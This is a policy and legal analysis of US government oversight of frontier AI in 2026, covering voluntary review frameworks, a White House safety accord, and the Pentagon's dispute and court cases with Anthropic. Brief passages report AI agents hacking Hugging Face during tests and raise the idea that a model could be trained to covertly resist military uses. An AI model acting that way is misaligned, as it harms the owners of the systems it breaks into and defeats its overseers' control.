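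The order doesn't penalize a developer that stays out. But *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a memo by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, warns that such a developer could be at a disadvantage in winning federal contracts, getting government cybersecurity help or becoming a trusted partner for someone else's model. Ropes & Gray adds that once most of an industry joins a voluntary scheme, people outside the industry start to treat it as the normal standard of care. A company that declined could then have trouble justifying its decision to customers, or to a judge after an accident.

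Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order was "voluntary and does almost nothing to protect Americans." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, by contrast, complained about the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism.'" Both could be right if companies feel unable to refuse a review that does little for the public.

### The clause that rules out licensing

Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in that section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce told Anthropic it needed a license. The progressive Center for American Progress says the government's conduct starkly contradicts the clause.

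Lutnick's use of the 2018 export statute went against the spirit of Section 3(c) but probably didn't violate it. The clause limits only what officials can do under Section 3. It doesn't reduce powers that Congress has granted elsewhere, such as those in the export statute, and Section 5 of the same order explicitly preserves them. A developer that took Section 3(c) as a promise that the government would never block a release read too much into it.

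Trump could not have created a general licensing system by executive order. Just Security, a law and policy publication, doubts that even the current Supreme Court would approve a new regulatory process for such a large industry without at least an arguable basis in statute. Calling the framework voluntary therefore protects it in court, because a company that agrees to a review has little to sue over.

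### The unpublished August framework

On August 4, three days after the order's deadline, the White House showed the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few other companies, and they agreed to it. The administration then declined to publish it, so what outsiders know comes mostly from unnamed sources, several of whom spoke to Nolan for *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

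By these accounts, the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk." Developers can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, and a mixed group of officials reviews it. The government reportedly wants models as close to launch-ready as possible.

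Testing a nearly finished product lets reviewers see the same safeguards that customers will, but it misses whatever happens earlier. OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during tests involving an unreleased model. A review shortly before launch would have come too late to prevent the hack.

Reviewers are to keep the submitted models in high-security environments and log access in detail. Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, and Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the review could delay research as well as sales, and these delays would add up from one model to the next.

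Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. Some companies that publish their weights may be glad to skip the review, while others fear that customers will prefer products that look government-approved. The gap is odd for security, because a check before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. A developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in one evening, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The Chinese laboratories that publish the best open models would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA, but American developers might.

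Several critics objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a nonprofit that favors enforceable AI rules, posted a coalition letter dated September 9 that urged Trump to release the framework. The group had argued in August that a rulebook doesn't work if only the companies know what is in it. Representative Lori Trahan wanted to put a civilian agency in charge, whose decisions the public could question. Thierer thought the administration was heading for something "more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach.

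These critics want different policies, but their complaint about secrecy is sound whoever is right about the rest. Without the text, smaller developers can't tell whether their next models are covered, and voters can't tell whether the review checks anything important.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump published the September 29 accord on his social network, Truth Social. It is two pages long, and one of those pages is for signatures. The administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", so despite its title, the accord deals with existing frontier models as well as future ones.

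*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed the accord: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Their chief executives signed in person, except at OpenAI, where the president, Greg Brockman, signed. Musk and Zuckerberg, who had lobbied against the May draft, both signed. Microsoft, which also develops frontier models, is not among the six.

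The companies agreed to four layers of control, similar to those a large bank uses to manage risk. The people who build and run the models have to monitor them. A separate internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a committee of independent board members receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems found. The monitoring has to cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The companies also promised to prevent their models from hacking into other systems, which several companies had recently failed to do.

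The accord has no equivalent of the government examiners who can read a bank's internal reports and order changes. As Mascellino describes the terms, the findings go to the company's own board. The signatories will also meet regularly to develop safety standards.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't specify what qualifications an outside auditor needs, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls to assess them, or agree on a scope so narrow that the serious risks fall outside it. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would profit from stricter rules, but the objection is a good one. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to public companies whose books they audit, for much the same reason.

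### The task force and its deadlines

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees the accord. The NSA's director decides which models the June order covers, so intelligence officials now lead both arrangements, which is the opposite of what Trahan asked for.

The task force adopted its charter on October 15. Gold reports that this gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle rapid AI development. The task force commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other research with both peaceful and military uses; and the control of models and accountability for them.

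The accord included no dates, but the task force and the companies agreed on some on December 3. The White House announced them in a statement, which The Jerusalem Post covered in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. SpaceX replaced xAI on the list after the two merged.

| Layer | What the companies agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a plan and timetable for the controls | December 31, 2026 |
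| Internal controls | Have minimum standards in place | January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire one | December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | "Aim" to meet and review compliance | January 31, 2027 |

The deadlines make the accord easier to check, since by New Year's Day anyone can ask whether a company has named an auditor. But as Stan notes, the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The minimum standards are due on the same day as the first board review, so the directors will probably meet before an auditor has tested anything against those standards.

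### What happens when a company breaks a promise

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. A signatory that never hires an auditor would face bad press and an annoyed president, but no fine under the accord itself. The June order is even weaker in this respect, because a developer that skips the review hasn't promised anything.

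Other laws can give a voluntary promise some force. In July 2023, days after Biden obtained voluntary pledges from leading developers, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) argued that the FTC could enforce them. The agency still pursues companies that deceive consumers about what their AI products can do, according to Holland & Knight (2026). California's SB 53, one of the state laws the administration dislikes, might do more to enforce the administration's accord than anything in the accord does. A large developer that writes its accord commitments into the safety plan SB 53 requires it to publish could face penalties if it then ignores the plan.

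Anthropic's promises of June 30 have more force than the accord, because Commerce can reimpose the export controls if the company breaks them.

### Voluntary, pressured and mandatory

Three terms help in judging whether any of these arrangements amounts to licensing. An arrangement is voluntary if a company can refuse it and lose only the benefits of the arrangement itself. It is mandatory if refusing would break a law or a legally binding order. A company is pressured if no law requires it to agree, but it has good reason to expect that officials will respond to a refusal by using some other power against it or withholding an unrelated favor.

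Pressure in this sense doesn't require an explicit threat. For example, a restaurant owner may feel pressure to give the health inspector free meals even if the inspector never asks for them.

The Fable and Mythos order was mandatory. The accord looks mostly voluntary, partly because it requires so little of the companies that sign. Microsoft's absence suggests that a large company could stay out, although it isn't clear whether officials asked it to sign. The August framework is harder to classify, because nobody outside the process knows what officials told the companies about refusing. The best evidence on how pressure works comes from a release before the framework existed.

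### OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned to make GPT-5.6 generally available in late June 2026, and showed the government the model and its release plans beforehand. On June 26 it instead launched a limited preview for a small group of partners whose participation it had "shared with the government." Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, collects the company's statements. OpenAI wrote that it had limited the launch at the government's request. On social media, Altman called the limited launch "bad news," contrasted it with the open launch the company had planned, and promised to work with the government to reach general availability as fast as possible.

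On July 8, twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

No publicly known law or order required OpenAI to wait, so the limited release wasn't mandatory. OpenAI may have limited it voluntarily, since it had some reasons of its own to be careful. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview in April without a government order, and a staged release gives a developer time to catch problems. Altman also had an incentive to blame Washington for a delay that would annoy customers.

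But his statement leaves little doubt that the company would have launched more widely if officials hadn't asked it not to. They asked within two weeks of forcing Anthropic's newest models offline, which OpenAI's lawyers had presumably noticed. On the day OpenAI opened its preview, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations. Both companies were therefore offering their newest models only to customers known to the government, Anthropic because of a legal order and OpenAI because of a request.

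"Pressured" is the best description, although the evidence is circumstantial. Nobody has produced evidence of a threat, and OpenAI hasn't complained of one. The July clearance is more ambiguous than the June request, because officials could have been either withdrawing a request or granting permission. Which it was depends on what OpenAI would have done if officials had asked for another month. Altman's promise to work with the government toward general availability suggests that the company would have waited, at least for a while.

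### The de facto licensing argument

Writing for the Center for American Progress, Conner argues that the administration's steps have together given it the functions of a licensing agency, though no single step created a licensing system. It now sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets the model early and decides when the public can have it. In Conner's account, the export order against Anthropic acts as an implicit threat behind every later request.

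Conner is most worried about favoritism. Because the rules and the list of trusted partners are secret, a president could give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. The president could also delay one company's release but not that of a competitor in which his family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, and Conner has no evidence that either has happened. Conner also acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

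In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, Juan Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute, by contrast, opposes FDA-style approval for AI because it invites political interference and lets big companies capture the regulator. But an agency like the FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds, give reasons and allow appeals, within limits set by Congress. Anthropic got its models back through private negotiations, and the public learned about the alleged flaw from the press. Londoño calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" and thinks it is worse than open licensing because a company can't appeal a decision that was never officially made.

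They differ about what should replace it. Conner wants Congress to regulate frontier models and to give the president a temporary power to restrict them, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Londoño wants a narrow statute that applies only to significant risks. Conner is a progressive who wants more federal oversight and Londoño is a libertarian who wants less, but both object to the secrecy and the lack of appeal.

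Londoño goes too far when he infers from the Fable episode that companies which refuse the government's tests will probably suffer retaliation. Anthropic hadn't refused them, and by Londoño's own account it claimed that officials had assured it the model was safe. The episode fits Conner's version better, since Sacks complained that Anthropic had refused a later request, not a test.

Developers seem to have got the delay of a licensing system without the security of a license. A licensed company knows that it may sell its product until the agency revokes the license, usually by a set procedure. Anthropic cooperated with the review and still lost its models within days.

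### The administration's case for cooperation

Supporters of the administration's approach can point to its speed. The six companies agreed on deadlines for auditors and internal controls about two months after signing the accord, while Congress had spent years debating AI without passing a statute on frontier AI. Officials can also revise voluntary standards quickly as the technology changes. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September that technological change had made an earlier House task force's recommendations "obsolete," Duball reports.

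Government testers also need the developers' help. "They're very complex," Trump said of frontier models, explaining why it's hard for outsiders to examine them. The NSA can test a model's hacking skills more easily if the people who built it show its staff how it works. Engineers who expect a penalty may be slower to mention a problem. A joint agreement puts the six companies on roughly equal terms, which individual promises would not.

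Sacks took the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu. Amodei and Zuckerberg, who signed it, each called it only a start.

The argument from speed is strong for the months after Mythos Preview, when officials had to do something before Congress could act, but it weakens with time. The complexity of the product is also a reason to give outsiders more access, and the accord gives the government none. Equal terms last only as long as every company keeps the promise. The first company to skip an audit to release a model sooner would gain an advantage, and its rivals would have no remedy. Just Security suggests watching what both sides gain from such arrangements. Here the companies avoid binding rules, and the White House gains influence over releases that Congress never gave it.

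### Whether a few episodes make a system

The charge of de facto licensing rests mainly on two episodes in June 2026, before the August framework was ready. Commerce acted against Anthropic after a report of a specific flaw, and lifted the controls after eighteen days. OpenAI waited twelve days before its broad release. The administration may have been improvising in response to the first models with such strong hacking skills, without intending to approve every later release.

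The framework also has gaps that a real licensing system wouldn't. It apparently leaves out open-weight models, and the order it is based on limits the government's early access to 30 days. Neither Conner nor Londoño cites a company that refused the review and suffered for it, or a model that officials permanently kept off the market.

On the other hand, the August framework made routine what officials had improvised in June. Officials now have an opportunity to ask for changes to every designated model, and every developer knows what happened to Anthropic. A licensing system can be effective without rejecting many applicants, because companies usually adjust their plans before they apply. The lack of open rejections is therefore weak evidence that developers feel free to refuse changes.

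The evidence so far shows that the government can delay the release of a closed frontier model by asking, and that it has done so at least once, but not that developers need approval for every release. The claim that voluntary agreements work as licensing is most convincing for the few companies that build the strongest closed models and also want federal contracts, and least convincing for developers who publish their models' weights.

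The administration could answer much of the criticism without revealing any classified tests. It could publish the framework's definitions, the names of the trusted partners, and a list of the models it has reviewed and how long each review took.

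## Defense contracts and the Defense Production Act

A federal agency, like any buyer, can turn down a company's product because it dislikes the terms. Unlike a private customer, the government can also declare a supplier a security risk and, under the Defense Production Act (DPA), order a company to serve the military first. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use both powers against Anthropic.

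### How federal buyers shape models

Military and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's main family of models, since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has had its own versions, called Claude Gov, on looser terms than the public gets. By January 2026 those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), one of the two main rulings in the dispute. Agencies with unusual needs can often get a different product by asking for one. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

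Trump has also used the government's buying power to influence what models say about politics. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which he signed on July 23, 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions accurately and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers don't deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. New contracts must include both principles, and a vendor that breaks them and doesn't fix the problem may have to pay for removing its model.

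The order is milder than its title suggests. A vendor can meet much of the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), and it usually doesn't have to hand over the weights. Federal buyers also have good reason to want accurate answers. But there is no accepted test for neutrality, so an official who dislikes a model's answer could threaten the vendor's contract. A developer that trains one model for all its customers might then change the model for everyone.

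Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about what the military may do with a model, not about the model's politics, though Trump later called the company "woke". On January 9, 2026, Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Rozenshtein notes that the department had 180 days to do so. Anthropic's contract terms still ruled out two uses.

### Two statutes for excluding a supplier

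The government normally has to give a contractor notice and a chance to respond before barring it from federal work. Congress has written separate procedures for suppliers that might sabotage government technology, and the Pentagon used two of them against Anthropic.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense legislation from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
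| Who can use it | The Pentagon | Any executive agency |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Purchases covered | Technology for national security systems, such as weapons and intelligence systems | A wider range of information technology |
| Main safeguards | A written finding that less intrusive measures won't work, and an explanation to Congress | The same, plus notice to the company and 30 days to respond, which can come later in an urgent case |
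| Where a company sues | Federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), within 60 days |
| Result for Anthropic | Unlawful (August 27, 2026) | Upheld (September 25, 2026) |

Either statute lets the Pentagon keep a supplier's products out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on those systems, but neither lets it forbid contractors from using the supplier for unrelated business. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, might have to keep Claude out of a fighter jet project but could still use it to answer emails from airlines.

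### The terms in dispute

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked the company to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run weapons without human control, and that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

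Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language from December to early March. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the DPA to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. This account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it in court. Despite the threat, Hegseth never issued an order under the DPA.

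The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that Anthropic's technology endangers military systems and the other implies that the military can't do without it. A negotiator might still make both to show how much Anthropic could lose by refusing.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" accept.

### The designation

Trump responded the next afternoon on Truth Social. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was ordering the designation and that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic."

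The formal paperwork came afterward, when Michael finished a four-page memo on March 2, the next business day, and Hegseth signed the determinations on March 3. Michael argued that AI models are opaque, that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. On March 4, the day Anthropic received formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." Within days, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

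The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies also cut off access. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic's own contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company estimated that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, mostly because of how other customers might react.

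### The California ruling

*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the 2018 act sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended Trump's and Hegseth's directives and the § 3252 designation on March 26. She ruled against the government on most of the case on August 27.

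Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology when they announced the measures, and Michael had cited its public statements as a reason to distrust it. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the terms without speaking publicly. Lin did not believe this, because the Pentagon had accepted similar restrictions for two years while giving the company a top secret facility clearance.

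This part of the ruling is more doubtful than Lin allowed. Hegseth first threatened the designation on February 24 as a penalty for refusing a contract term, and Anthropic could presumably have avoided it by signing. That suggests the refusal mattered at least as much as the publicity. But Amodei had published an essay on the subject in January, newspapers were already covering the dispute, and an agency that only wanted different terms had no need to denounce the company's "arrogance." Both motives were probably present. The government had to show that it would have acted without the unlawful motive, and its own memo made that difficult.

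Lin also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government excluded it. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which required similar steps before officials labeled Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, a "Chinese military company." A hearing could also have helped the Pentagon by catching an error in Michael's memo, which warned that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation. The company has no access to a model once the military has installed it. The government later dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

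Her reading of § 3252 was the least controversial part. The statute covers the risk that an adversary will secretly sabotage a system, and Anthropic had stated its objections openly. The Pentagon also never told Congress which less intrusive measures it had considered, and the wrong under secretary wrote the risk assessment. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic.

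Anthropic lost one of its broader claims, that Trump had no power at all to order agencies to stop using its products. Lin also said the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit rulings

Anthropic fared worse in the second case. On April 8 three judges refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while they considered it. The United States had been at war with Iran since February 28, and the judges didn't want to manage the military's purchases of AI during the fighting. They weighed this against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company," according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They also described the company's refusal as the impetus for the designation, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*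 (2026). Lin, by contrast, put more weight on Anthropic's public statements.

At the hearing in May, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). On September 25, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled for the Pentagon. He wrote that it had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority concluded that Hegseth was responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology and had not exceeded his powers under the statute or the Constitution. Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fit the statute's definition of a supply chain risk.

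The wording of the two statutes partly explains the difference. A court applying § 3252 has to ask whether a supplier might act as an adversary, whereas § 4713 covers manipulation by "any person," so hostility matters less. The majority's conclusion is easier to accept for future models than for installed ones, because a company that strongly objects to some military uses could train its next model to resist them, and the Pentagon's testers might not notice.

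But that risk exists with every developer of opaque models, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than its competitors'. If the Pentagon may exclude a supplier because of what it could conceivably do, without evidence that it intends to, the definition covers almost every supplier. Anthropic made this objection on October 13, when it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

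The statutes can't explain why the courts disagreed about the Constitution. Both courts considered whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process, and they reached opposite results about events in the same week. Neither court has to follow the other's decision.

### The position in December 2026

The request for a rehearing was still pending on November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government was expected to appeal Lin's August decision.

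For now, the D.C. Circuit's ruling matters more for the Pentagon's own purchases. "Anthropic is still a designated Supply Chain Risk," Michael wrote in September, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The result is similar to what MeriTalk, a government technology news site, described in April after the courts first split. Anthropic can't get Pentagon contracts, and contractors can't use Claude in their Pentagon work. But contractors can use it for other customers, and civilian agencies can buy it.

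The rest of the government has kept working with the company. In April, news outlets reported that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was deploying Anthropic's Mythos model. Four days after the September ruling, Amodei signed Trump's safety accord. Officials may distrust Anthropic's contract terms but trust its engineering, but a designation for possible sabotage is an odd way to settle a dispute over contract terms.

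### Whether the military should accept a supplier's limits

The Pentagon's defenders argue that Congress, the courts and elected leaders should decide which military uses of AI are acceptable, and that a supplier's terms shouldn't add further limits. They point out that voters can remove a president who misuses the military but not the chief executive of a software company. The terms could also cause practical problems, since soldiers may disagree about what counts as "autonomous" or "mass" and can't stop to consult a contract during an attack. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call the company for permission if it needed an exception. Needing to make that call would be a serious flaw in a weapons system, even if the company always agreed.

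The Pentagon also said it didn't want to do either of the things Anthropic prohibits. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If so, the limits would have hardly constrained the military or added much protection.

Anthropic's supporters answer that "lawful" is a weak limit when the law is old and the government's lawyers interpret it in secret. Congress has passed no general rules for autonomous weapons or for AI analysis of data about Americans, and Rozenshtein thinks this lack of rules is the real cause of the dispute. Supporters also argue that a manufacturer knows things about its product that a buyer doesn't. An aircraft company can say that a plane can't safely carry a certain load without being accused of trying to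 control the air force.

The military's argument justifies buying from another supplier. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and by May it had agreements with eight AI companies. But the argument doesn't justify punishing the company that refused. A supplier that risks losing its other customers whenever it rejects a term isn't really negotiating. Punishment would also give suppliers a reason to keep quiet about weaknesses in their products, which the Pentagon needs to know about.

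The government's lawyers pointed out that even if the Pentagon changed suppliers, Claude could still reach military systems through a contractor that had built it into another product. But the Pentagon could prevent this by writing a ban on Claude into the relevant contracts, without calling Anthropic a potential saboteur. At a hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer declined to answer yes or no.

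Former military leaders, civil liberties groups, technology companies' trade associations and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Rozenshtein, whose analysis of the DPA appears below, also filed one. The docket lists a single brief for the Pentagon, from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute. The number of briefs is little evidence of who is right on the law, and two of the three judges weren't persuaded, but it suggests that many companies think they could be next. *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association expressed concern on the day of the September ruling.

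### What the Defense Production Act allows

Unlike a supply chain designation, which keeps a company out of military work, the DPA can force a company to do it. Phil Gramm, a former chair of the Senate Banking Committee, called the act "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law," according to *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, published by the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for smaller government.

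Agencies regularly use the power to put government orders first, including orders for software. The allocation power covers services and facilities as well as goods. During the Korean War, officials used it to divide copper and aluminum between military and civilian factories. Presidents have seldom used it since, though Trump and Biden used the act to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

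Companies that willfully disobey a priority or allocation order can face criminal penalties. The act defines "national defense" broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure, so an order about a model that can hack power grids wouldn't need a direct connection to a war.

Congress has renewed the act many times, but an order issued in December 2026 would be valid only if Congress had extended the main powers past their September 30 expiry date. Trump's October announcement of DPA money for refineries suggests that his administration considered at least part of the act usable. It doesn't prove that the powers to compel companies are in force, because an agency can sometimes spend money that Congress provided earlier even after its power to issue new orders has lapsed. A few sections don't expire, including one that protects companies from lawsuits for obeying a DPA order.

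### Biden's reporting duties

Biden applied the Defense Production Act's information-gathering power to AI in Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023. Companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which experts try to make a model behave dangerously. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have required these reports every quarter. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

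The National Taxpayers Union called this a clear overreach, arguing that AI had an extremely limited connection with national defense. As evidence that the danger was remote, it cited a $5 million prize for a model that could match a gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This argument is now much weaker, because AI systems reached that standard in July 2025 and the Pentagon runs frontier models on classified networks. The union also argued that Congress had never meant to give the president the power to license new technology. That is still a good reason to read the act narrowly, although Biden's order only required reports and blocked no releases.

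### Three possible orders

Suppose that the act's powers are in force and a president wants to use them on a frontier developer.

The Pentagon could probably require priority service, so that if computing power were scarce, a developer would have to process the military's requests before those of other customers. This is the purpose of the priority power, which Rozenshtein considers well established. But the order would change only the Pentagon's place in the queue. Under Commerce's rules, a company can normally reject an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, so a developer might keep its usage restrictions. Commerce can direct otherwise, and lawyers would then argue about whether those restrictions are ordinary terms or part of the product.

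An order to hand over safety test results has a weaker but still reasonable legal basis. Biden's order is a precedent, although no court ruled on whether it was lawful. The government's case would be strongest if it asked once for results that a company already had and explained how they would help it assess the defense industry. A permanent duty to run new tests would be harder to defend. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argue that Congress meant the information power to help administer the rest of the act, mainly by finding weak points in supply chains. They also argue that forcing companies to hand over a model fits none of the DPA's powers neatly. Even if they are wrong, the power to demand information doesn't include a power to stop a release, so an official who learned that a model was dangerous would need some other law to keep it off the market.

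An order to retrain a model without its restrictions would be the hardest to defend. The act lets the president require companies to accept and perform contracts, but it doesn't clearly let the government demand a product that a company doesn't make. By default, the Commerce Department's rules let companies refuse such orders. The government could cite the act's definition of "services", which includes developing critical technology. But courts have been reluctant to find sweeping powers in vague statutes, and a judge might compare the order to the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York rejected one of those requests. The FBI relied on a much vaguer law than the DPA, so the comparison only partly helps Anthropic. Anthropic could also argue that the government was forcing it to express values it rejects, a free speech question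 that no court has settled.

Hegseth's demand fell between priority service and retraining. He asked for the existing model without two contractual limits. Anthropic could argue that this would be a new product, since it has never sold Claude without those limits. The government could answer that the model's weights would be identical. In the California case, Anthropic acknowledged that the limits were purely contractual and that it couldn't enforce them technically, which helps the government. Removing two sentences from a contract looks more like a change in the terms of sale than a new product. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power favors the government, though he doesn't consider either side's argument conclusive.

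The threat of a DPA order can work even if the order would fail in court. Because disobeying an order carries criminal penalties, a company that received one would probably have to obey it while asking a judge for emergency relief. Anthropic refused despite the threat, and Hegseth chose the designation instead of a DPA order.

### The emergency powers

Two other laws give the president wide powers in an emergency, but neither suits the oversight of American AI companies at home.

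The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers dealings with foreigners, so it gives the government no obvious power to inspect a model that an American company trains in Texas and sells to Americans. The Supreme Court has also become less willing to read the act broadly, and in early 2026 it struck down most of the tariffs Trump had imposed under the act.

Even if the Communications Act let a president close data centers during a war such as the one with Iran, the closures would also shut down the hospitals, banks and government offices that rely on them. The act has no procedure for testing a model or attaching conditions to its release. Ball and Frazier reject both laws as a basis for mandatory review because courts would be unlikely to accept such stretched readings.

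## Consumer protection, securities law and investigations by state attorneys general

Federal and state laws prohibit AI companies, like carmakers and banks, from misleading customers or investors. These laws apply whether or not a company sells to the Pentagon, and officials can enforce them without declaring an emergency or finding a threat to national security.

### What the FTC has to prove

Under Section 5, the FTC has to prove different things for a deceptive practice and an unfair one.

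A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect what that person buys or does. Omissions can be deceptive as well as statements, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* traces the test to a policy statement the FTC issued in 1983. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that any particular customer believed the claim.

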